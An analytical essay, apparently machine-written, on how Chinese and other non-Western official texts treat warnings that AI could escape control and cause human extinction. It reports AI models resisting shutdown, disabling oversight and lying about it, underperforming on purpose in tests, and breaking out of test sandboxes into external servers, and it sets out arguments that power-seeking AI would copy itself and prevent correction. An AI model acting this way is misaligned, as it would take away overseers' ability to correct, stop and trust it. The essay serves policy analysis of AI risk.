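# How AI extinction warnings are received and reframed in China, Russia, Iran and the Global South

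## The extinction argument and how to read official replies to it

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity entered international politics in 2023. Most people issuing them are researchers and company heads in the United States and Britain. They argue that future AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave people alive but permanently unable to decide their own future. The risk of either outcome is usually called extinction risk or existential risk. The warnings mainly concern superintelligence, a form of AI that does not exist yet and would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

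Governments outside the West did little to shape the warnings that AI could cause human extinction, yet a remedy such as a halt to the most advanced AI development would need several of them to agree. Officials and media in China, Russia, Iran and the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America have responded with endorsement, suspicion, silence and demands. To judge those responses, a reader needs to understand the extinction argument and have some idea of which official texts are credible.

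### The argument in four premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave one of the most detailed versions, with a probability for each step. A shorter version, which keeps the parts that matter most to governments, runs as follows:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
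2. The goals that such AI pursues may differ from the goals people meant to give it.
3. People may fail to notice and correct the difference before the AI can prevent correction.
4. Competition between companies and between states discourages the caution that would make correction likely.

Therefore humanity may lose control of its future for good, and may die out.

Premise 1 rests partly on forecasts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put a 50 per cent chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that the estimated dates have moved much closer since. The premise also rests on the idea that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this are arguably visible already in coding agents'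 work for AI engineers. Doubters reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice, which would slow the process down.

As for premise 2, a system's goals can go wrong in a couple of ways. Designers may reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system learns to maximise the stand-in. Or the system may learn a goal that only coincided with the right one during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review initiated by governments, describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. A superintelligence with a fault like this could do harm without hating anyone. Rendall and colleagues recall Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project that floods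 an anthill, whose engineers have nothing against ants. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and continued existence, so systems with very different misdirected goals could all seek these things. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out the right values for itself. This objection depends on a contested view in ethics, and a system could recognise the right values and still not act on them.

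In reply to the suggestion that people could just switch a dangerous AI off, Rendall and colleagues argue that a system able to foresee a shutdown would have reason to prevent it, since being off defeats almost any aim. They add that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on. Laboratory tests have produced crude versions of this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models told by researchers to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models can also increasingly tell a test from real use, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it once was. None of this establishes that a superintelligence would succeed in preventing a shutdown. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Rose Hadshar (2023) found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

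Unlike the other premises, premise 4 isn't strictly necessary to the argument, but it makes premise 3 more likely. A developer who stops to test falls behind competitors who don't. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some proponents of the argument believe that rivalry between superpowers will encourage cutting corners on safety research. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk has also indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

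Suppose each of the first three premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The conclusion then has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. If competition raises the third premise's chance to 90 per cent, the conclusion's chance rises to about 44 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and Carlsmith cautions that his own are subjective estimates for loosely defined claims. Official replies vary so much because a government can doubt one premise and reject the conclusion, or accept the first three and argue only about who is to blame for the fourth.

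Some versions of the extinction argument need fewer steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes 14 chains from 12 speakers that depend on the AI having misaligned goals. Six more chains, from four speakers, rely only on the gap in intelligence, on the grounds that weaker beings cannot bargain with an AI whatever its goals are.

Loss of control here means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Misuse means that people deliberately use a working system to cause harm, through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction and misuse as malicious use, with a further category for systemic effects such as lost jobs. The first two can overlap, since a malicious person could instruct a system to escape control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential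 Risk* (2025) treats misuse as a separate route to extinction, for instance through a pathogen that an obedient AI helped to design.

AI is already causing harms such as biased decisions, scams and invasions of privacy, and regulators can address many of them country by country without taking a view on superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their review to risks from the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. This division of labour is defensible, since a United Nations panel takes the broader view, but it means that the best-known international document on AI safety omits several of the harms that critics of the extinction warning care about most.

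### From one sentence to a declaration

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence also signed. These three signed as individuals, and their signatures do not commit the Chinese or Russian governments. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety also called it crucial to address harms that people around the world already feel.

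Five months later, the British government brought 28 countries and the European Union together at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China, India, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among its non-Western participants, along with Japan and South Korea, whose classification as non-Western is debatable. Russia, Iran and South Africa are not listed. Their absence is weak evidence that they refused to join, because the list covers the countries that attended the summit, although New Zealand joined a year later.

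The word "extinction" does not appear in the Declaration. Its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and distinguished intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is roughly premises 2 and 3 in diplomatic language. Premise 4 is missing, since the text mentions accelerating investment but not rivalry between states. The text also covers human rights, bias, privacy and the development gap at some length, so a government could sign with almost any of these in mind. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the Declaration imposed no new requirements. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India.

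### Four kinds of reply

A government or newspaper that meets the extinction warning can do one of four things with it.

- Adopt it, by accepting that AI itself could escape control with catastrophic results. Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, did this in a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves.
- Reframe it, by keeping the subject while changing the danger, the culprit or the cure. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, used a foreword to the 2026 safety report to tie AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power.
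- Dismiss it as false, self-serving or a distraction. Sheehan describes critics for whom catastrophic risk draws attention away from biased sentencing software.
- Ignore it, by discussing the dangers of AI without mentioning this one. An official Chinese explainer of a July 2024 Communist Party decision covered jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations" and made no explicit reference to frontier risks.

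A single government can give all four replies in different texts. Adopting and reframing are the hardest to tell apart. In his foreword, Vaishnaw also calls safety and security critical priorities and approves of testing models for dangerous capabilities, so he is not simply changing the subject. One rough test is to ask whether a proposal would still make sense if loss of control were impossible. Fair access to computing power would make just as much sense, while a threshold at which developers must stop training would lose much of its point. Ignoring is the hardest reply to prove, since a single overlooked speech would refute the claim that a government had ignored the argument.

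### Who speaks for a government

In December 2016, after Donald Trump took a telephone call from Taiwan's president, *The Guardian* ran a headline saying Chinese "state media" had urged a plan to seize the island by force. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) traces the story to an editorial in *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid under the Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, judges the authority of a comment by where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy. Michael Swaine used this approach in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* to sort Chinese comment on the American military shift towards Asia around 2011. He found a handful of authoritative or nearly authoritative statements and about a hundred non-authoritative pieces. Foreign Ministry spokespeople were muted and at times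 conciliatory, while the signed articles were far harsher, so someone who read only the non-authoritative pieces would have misjudged the official line.

Chinese texts on AI rank roughly as follows. Speeches by the general secretary, Xi Jinping, and central directives, which are orders and guidelines from the Party leadership or the State Council (the cabinet), rank highest. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* explains that directives carry the collective authority of the whole leadership. Next come the Party's own publications, above all *People's Daily* editorials and the theory journal *Qiushi*, though an article signed by an individual scholar there carries less weight than one from an editorial team. Ministry documents are third. They may have more legal force than Party publications, but each commits only one ministry. Ordinary state newspapers such as *Global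 Times* rank below these, followed by scholars' essays. English-language editions for foreigners are the weakest evidence of policy, though they are good evidence of how Beijing wants to be seen.

A phrase can gain authority when more senior officials adopt it. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to remain "always under human control", which Sheehan treats as soft law from a single ministry. In October 2023 Xi put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, making them a principle of the top leadership.

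Exact wording matters because the Party governs partly through fixed formulas, or *tifa*. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes how the leadership marked a change in economic policy in 2013 by replacing the "fundamental role" of markets with their "decisive role". Officials show loyalty by repeating each new formula word for word. English editions obscure these distinctions. The Party's English version of its July 2024 decision has "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds much more like regulation.

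Scholars rank low but are still worth reading, because Chinese academics sit on the bodies that advise the government and often have more influence on policy than their American peers. Gao has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is AI's greatest risk?"), by Dong Ting, treats "existential risks" as an American framing that draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems. The essay shows that this idea circulates in a leading university, but not that the foreign ministry holds it.

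Miller's scheme suits a state in which one party runs the ministries and the press. Elsewhere the same texts carry different weight.

| Text | Russia | Iran | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Highest, with presidential decrees | The Supreme Leader's outranks the elected president's | A promise until cabinet or parliament acts |
| Party journal | No close equivalent; the ruling party follows the president | No ruling party of the Chinese kind | Commits the party, not the state |
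| Ministry document | Carries out the president's line | Weaker; the Leader's office or security bodies can override it | Often the actual policy, open to challenge in court |
| State newspaper | *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* publishes laws officially; its commentary weighs less | Depends on its patron; the Leader appoints the head of *Kayhan* | Little weight; most of the press is private |
| Scholar's essay | Low, unless the author advises the Kremlin | Low, sometimes a sign of factional debate | Independent opinion |
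| English edition | For foreigners, as with the broadcaster RT | For foreigners, as with Press TV | Often the original, since the central government works in English |

Public disagreement also means different things in different countries. An Indian newspaper's mockery of talk of extinction is no evidence of the cabinet's position, while the same mockery in a Chinese newspaper shows at least that the censors will tolerate it. A hostile editorial in Tehran may express the view of one faction in a quarrel with another.

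### Safety, security and control in translation

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). The Russian *bezopasnost* has the same range. Russia's Security Council is the *Sovet Bezopasnosti*, and workplace safety rules are *tekhnika bezopasnosti*. So "AI safety" in either language may refer to an AI that escapes human control, a hacked server, or a chatbot that embarrasses the government. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

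Analysts disagree about what *anquan* means when Chinese companies and officials apply it to AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found strongly similar to Western thinking about catastrophic risk. Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project in 2025, objected that ten of the 17 had also helped to draft government standards in which *anquan* means something else. Those standards require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and name 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Colville's evidence shows what the word means in those standards but not what it means everywhere, because a company can censor its chatbot and also test it for dangerous abilities. The July 2024 Party decision, for instance, places *anquan* for AI after food, drug and biological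 safety, and covers the content of generative AI in a separate passage. Sheehan concludes that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

The term "loss of control" (*shikong*) is also ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military lawyer Li Qiang, acknowledges that Chinese literature has no established definition of it for AI. Li proposes that it means a system fails to operate in line with human-intended objectives, or humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. But the entry also covers loss of control over nuclear, biological, chemical and missile know-how, by which Li means terrorists getting weapons knowledge from a model, which in English would be called misuse.

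English usage is also inconsistent. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a European Union code in which the term covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under that wording, a fault that engineers fix the same day might qualify. The definition in the 2026 safety report requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it because it excludes lesser cases. Two delegations could therefore sign a statement about preventing loss of control while meaning quite different events.

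Take the stock phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" (*anquan, kekao, kekong*), which Chinese leaders have applied to AI for years. It has at least four possible meanings:

- National independence: the technology is secure from foreign interference, its supply is dependable and China controls it. Sheehan thinks the context long pointed to this reading.
- Censorship: the system's output stays within political limits. Li's glossary refers to filters that ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content".
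- Ordinary engineering: the product works and its operator can manage it.
- Human survival: people keep command over AI that might otherwise threaten them. Li quotes a Chinese safety framework that uses the phrase just before a promise to prevent uncontrolled risks to humanity's survival.

The three adjectives alone don't show which of these meanings applies, but the surrounding words help. A State Council text on spreading AI through the economy, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "security and controllability" with forward-looking planning and openness. Nothing in that list suggests a runaway machine. The best clue is often what an organisation must do to comply, whether that is filtering answers, buying domestic chips or showing that it can stop a model.

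### Regional labels and sincerity

"Global South" is a loose political label for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*, interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners and found that the term often implies sameness, underdevelopment and technological illiteracy across more than 70 countries. Many interviewees used it anyway because American funders and journals recognise it. One South African interviewee objected that China and South Africa both use the label, but "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same". Radiya-Dixit and Christin doubt that the common substitute "Majority World" would be any better, and recommend naming particular countries and communities. That is clearly right for claims about what someone thinks or wants.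 The label is still useful when governments adopt it themselves, as Vaishnaw did by writing on behalf of "India and the Global South", because it then shows whom a minister claims to represent, though not whether Kenya or Brazil accepts the claim.

"Non-Western" is worse, since it defines countries by what they are not. It groups China, which builds frontier models, with countries that mostly buy them, and Iran, which is under heavy sanctions, with Singapore. The Bletchley signatories include both Western and non-Western countries.

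Even a correctly translated and attributed authoritative text states a government's position, which may differ from what its leaders believe. Sheehan notes that China had good reason to sign at Bletchley whether or not its leaders feared frontier AI, because Chinese officials worry about being excluded from international rule-making. Wang adds that Party leaders argue in internal channels and publish only what they have settled, so public unanimity is weak evidence that they have no private doubts. The same caution applies to Western company heads who warn of extinction and keep building AI. Sam Altman has described superintelligence as probably the biggest danger to humanity's survival, yet his company, OpenAI, remains a leading developer. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than statements. For China, Sheehan suggests looking for a new institution with power over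 frontier safety, or rules that make developers test their models for particular dangers.

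## How China's official texts treat loss of control over AI

Chinese officials first treated human control of AI as something users should have. In 2021 an expert committee led by the Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan called for AI to remain "always under human control" in its ethical norms. The committee wanted people to be free to refuse an AI service, stop using it or suspend the system at any time. It did not explain what might cause people to lose that control, and its rule applies equally to customer-service software and a superintelligence.

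In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed a warning that AI could threaten human survival. The idea had become much more prominent in official texts over five years, though mostly in non-binding ones. Most of these non-binding texts come from bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more power over AI and online data than any other Chinese regulator.

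### The frameworks of 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists risks and countermeasures. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, this text contains China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario. TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. Apart from the self-awareness, this is the familiar argument about power-seeking. Western proponents usually leave self-awareness out, because a system can acquire resources without being conscious, and including it makes the danger sound more distant than the argument requires.

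The State Council revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and added AI safety to a list of concerns that also includes epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan outranks anything from TC260. However, it doesn't describe an AI emergency, and *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", is so broad that a provincial official could comply by preparing for the failure of a traffic-control system. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks. He asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and officials have repeated that list since.

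In version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, TC260 made the scenario more specific, writing that AI might undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and only then acquire resources, replicate and seek power. The committee also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the CAC's website, an expert explained that this principle guards against risks to human survival and development, and mentioned a scenario of "AI breaking loose". The regulator's own website therefore carried the idea that AI might endanger humanity's survival at least a year before *Qiushi* printed it, though in a signed expert commentary.

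*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) gives the fullest account of version 2.0. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 puts loss of control first and recommends a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". It also warns that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and tells developers to keep sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, welcomed the update for bringing "existential risks" into policy. Hong's examples were AI-assisted weapons and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour, so the phrase covers misuse as well as loss of control. Some of the countermeasures are thin. Against criminals retraining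 freely downloadable models, for example, TC260 proposes little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

The catalogue of nearly thirty risks is non-binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the voluntary risk framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster. Some evidence supports this, since TC260 drafted a map of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 within four months, and invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks ten days after version 2.0 came out. They also think the intended readers are mainly Chinese, because version 2.0 was released during a domestic cybersecurity week, while the Chinese government took a different initiative to the United Nations a week later. Version 1.0 also had an English translation, so the translation of version 2.0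 is weak evidence that it was aimed at foreign readers.

### Xi's words and the rules for agents

Xi had long called for controllable AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, traces in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* when he began to speak of control being lost. He raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. He is first known to have used *shikong* (loss of control) about AI specifically on 17 July, in a public speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said there that AI should "always remain under human control", wording close to that of the 2021 norms, and asked officials to watch for "inherent and secondary" risks.

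Arcesati thinks the distinction may show concern about flaws in the models themselves, not just about how people use them. She doubts that it shows worry about misaligned goals in the sense Western safety researchers mean. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's top theory journal had suggested a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power in a world full of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, points to the position of the passage. Safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI, and Xi had now given it real space twice within a few days. Lu thinks Chinese decision-makers saw the problem as distant while Chinese models lagged, and that they also want to look like credible leaders to foreign audiences who fear AI. Both motives probably operate, but concern about the problem should grow with each more capable Chinese model,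 while the wish to look credible abroad should fade if those audiences lose interest.

In May, between Xi's two remarks, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. The guidelines contain the most concrete duties of any text so far. Developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a danger alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. In this context, the phrase means an agent that misbehaves at work until an engineer stops it, which is much less serious than the irrecoverable loss of control in the 2026 international safety report. The techniques still overlap, since a company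 that can't stop a misbehaving booking agent is unlikely to be able to stop a more capable system.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 24 July, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which compares the models to an examination candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that covers the Earth in paperclips because it has no other goal. He cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI gets entirely out of control, and also presents the opposite view, held by the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun. Zhong concludes that a growing body of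 opinion regards the risk as real.

He calls for faster governance and rules out refusing to develop AI. He faults the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation, and the United States for leaving safety to the market, citing the July escape as proof. He keeps almost all of the Western warning but changes who is to blame, presenting competition between states, the fourth premise of the extinction argument, as a failing of American policy.

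### Version 3.0

TC260 published its third framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua. Earlier versions had described loss of control as something a future AI might do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also lists some of the warning signs among the defects of existing models. A model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose after noticing that they were in a test, or broke out of isolation into real external systems. According to the framework, such behaviour puts in question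 whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are still valid.

They also address recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The preface refers to a "self-accelerating" trend and says people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. One principle promises timely measures against risks to the public, national security and "human survival and development". Another commits China to study shared norms for catastrophic AI risk.

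TC260 also makes the promotion of innovation the "first priority" and says that regulators should leave room for error in new applications. It lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chips and software. Two days after the release, the law scholar Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster CCTV that the framework is guidance without legal force, but that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies. Wen attributed most of the changes to AI agents, because what they do online now has effects in the physical world.

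Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes the English release as a sign that the authorities were aiming at Western readers. This is weak evidence because the earlier versions also came out in English. The main text is better evidence of the intended audience, since its instructions to developers, operators and users would be odd if written only for foreigners.

### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

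The strongest statement appeared on 16 November in the journal's printed edition. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) describes four difficulties. First, the technology changes by itself, so what regulators must govern keeps changing, and Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution. Second, risks cross borders. Third, a few rich countries hold 87 per cent of large models, according to World Bank figures cited in the essay. Fourth, societies disagree about values, with Western countries starting from the individual and developing countries giving more weight to the public interest and fair development.

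The passage on survival comes under the second of these, after forged recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan writes that, "more alarming still", frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During a *zhineng baofa*, or "intelligence explosion", AI may develop goals at odds with human expectations, and major risks "threatening human survival" may even appear. The passage contains, in some form, the first three premises of the extinction argument: rapid growth in ability, goals that differ from the intended ones, and weakening human control.

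In the essay, though, the sentence does a particular job. The next one observes that such risks ignore borders and that no country can manage them alone, which leads to the case for the international institutions that China favours. Qing Yuan then asks for several things:

- open sharing of tools that detect risks, trace vulnerabilities and identify deepfakes
- respect for each country's choice of its own way to regulate, with room for industry to experiment
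- "red lines" that nobody may cross, which the essay does not specify
- systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI stays under human control
- computing power, training and simple applications for poorer countries
- joint work on uncontroversial subjects first, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief

Qing Yuan does not propose a slowdown, a capability level at which developers should stop, or outside inspection of laboratories. Nearly all the listed proposals would make just as much sense if loss of control were impossible, though the red lines and the monitoring are partial exceptions. The work would also start with the easy subjects, which is a reasonable way to build trust between rivals but leaves the danger that Qing Yuan calls most alarming for some later stage.

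Readers disagree about the essay's significance. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, while others may take it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also take *baofa* more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence. The clauses about divergent goals and human survival keep their meaning under either translation, so the choice matters less than it seems to.

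The timing of the essay is one reason to treat it as policy. It appeared in print three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, when editors had good reason to be careful. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website also reprinted its opening part under the title "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". The reprint kept the survival passage word for word, which suggests the editors did not regret publishing it. But a reprint by the same institution adds no authority to the original. The byline also gives no office or affiliation, and such an article carries less weight than one from the journal's editorial team.

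The demand for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI "always under human control" appears in almost identical terms in Zhong's commentary, in version 3.0 and in Qing Yuan's essay, and it closely follows what Xi asked for in July. Party formulas spread through this kind of repetition. The claim about an intelligence explosion has not been repeated in this way, and none of the passages that Qing Yuan quotes from Xi mention survival. Most likely, the leadership now allows the extinction argument into its own theory journal but has committed itself only to human control. That interpretation will have to change if ministries start to repeat the survival sentence.

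### Scientists and the safety institute

Ten months before the essay, a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed a scientist who went further. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 extinction statement and directs a safety institute in Beijing. In the part of the interview in 人民日报 (2026), the paper's Chinese text, Zeng argues that the current way of aligning models, which trains them on people's feedback, will probably fail for superintelligence. He hopes systems will develop their own moral intuition and empathy. He says that building the first superintelligence may not need international cooperation but making it safe for everyone does, and that the world needs a body that can act effectively. He would rather slow the pace slightly than push humanity into a danger from which it can't recover. *Superintelligence development*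 (China Daily, 2026) is an English version, published as an opinion piece with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. Censors evidently tolerate the view that Qing Yuan left out, at least from a named scientist.

Zeng's colleagues share his concern to varying degrees. Xue Lan, whose committee wrote the 2021 norms, joined Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a 2024 *Science* article urging governments to be ready to halt the development of AI with worrying abilities. In March 2024, Huang Tiejun's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines, including systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and systems that seek power. Both of these red lines resemble the scenario in TC260's first framework, which came out six months later. This suggests that scientists' ideas reach the regulators, although the drafters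 could have found them elsewhere.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues in his "45-degree law" that safety and capability should rise together over the long run, and he thinks safety has fallen behind. In 2025 the laboratory published a scheme that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones according to their dangerous abilities. Developers are required to suspend work on red-zone models or their deployment, a kind of threshold the *Qiushi* essay lacks. The scheme is not binding on any company, however, and the laboratory placed no model in the red zone in its own tests.

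Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, worries instead that current AI is unreliable. In his programme for a "third generation" of AI, he argues that present methods are fragile and hard to explain, and that researchers should improve them by adding knowledge and reasoning. Zhang's position is compatible with Zeng's, but the two lead to different spending decisions.

Several of these people also helped create China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which made its debut around the Paris summit of February 2025. The British and American institutes were set up as government bodies to test frontier models, while the association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Zhou's laboratory and the Beijing academy. Its main job has been to represent China in international discussions. Sheehan had suggested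 watching for a new institution with authority over frontier safety. The association has good scientists, but it has no such authority and cannot make a company hand over a model.

### Spreading AI through the economy

Government policy meanwhile promotes the use of AI in almost everything. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 per cent use of intelligent devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Industrial policy thus promotes the same agents that the 2026 frameworks discuss at length. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

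Chinese companies tend to take a similar view. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the dangers that American firms debate, and suggested that developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". Thorbecke, who reports the remark, calls acceleration the wrong answer for both countries, and notes that a paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng describes the behaviour of agents as "untrustworthy". Xu's reasoning was soon challenged in August, when the Chinese model Kimi K3, released a month earlier, got round the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute. Other firms are openly working towards AI that improves itself, a trend that TC260 says needs vigilance. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". According to the LessWrong post, Chinese firms seem to have begun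 to believe in AI that matches people, but not yet in AI that far exceeds them. If that is right, they are calm about extinction because they do not expect AI that powerful, and a surprisingly capable model could change their view.

The Chinese public has been optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The true gap may be smaller, because Ipsos surveys people online and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the general population. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article by Lily Kuo carried by The Straits Times, reports that many Chinese people see doomsday warnings as remote and Western. Kuo imagines that Beijing would respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the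 internet and detaining those responsible.

Trusting that people can cut the power amounts to denying the third premise, since it assumes they will notice and correct a fault in time. Parts of version 3.0 count against that assumption. TC260 describes models that interfere with their own shutdown. Cutting the power in China also wouldn't stop copies of a model running abroad, and TC260 concedes that the makers of freely downloadable models, in which Chinese companies specialise, can't repair every copy after release.

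Job losses are a more immediate worry. TC260 wrote in version 2.0 that AI reduces the value of labour and causes a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor", whereas version 1.0 referred only vaguely to changing views of employment. The DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli, one of the few prominent pessimists in the industry, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He expected AI to take over some human work within five to ten years and most of the rest in the following decade. His fear doesn't depend on loss of control, because it concerns systems that do what their owners want.

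### Whose control?

There are two possible explanations for these texts. Chinese leaders may fear that AI will act against everyone's wishes, including their own. Or "human control" may be a euphemism for control by the Communist Party, and the danger may be a technology that lets other people speak, organise or cut off supplies. Sheehan and Singer combine the two when they describe the Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Individual passages still fit one explanation better than the other.

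| Passage | If leaders fear autonomous AI | If "control" means the Party's |
|---|---|---|
| Models that disable shutdown scripts or hide abilities from testers (2026) | Expected | Hard to explain, since nothing political is at stake |
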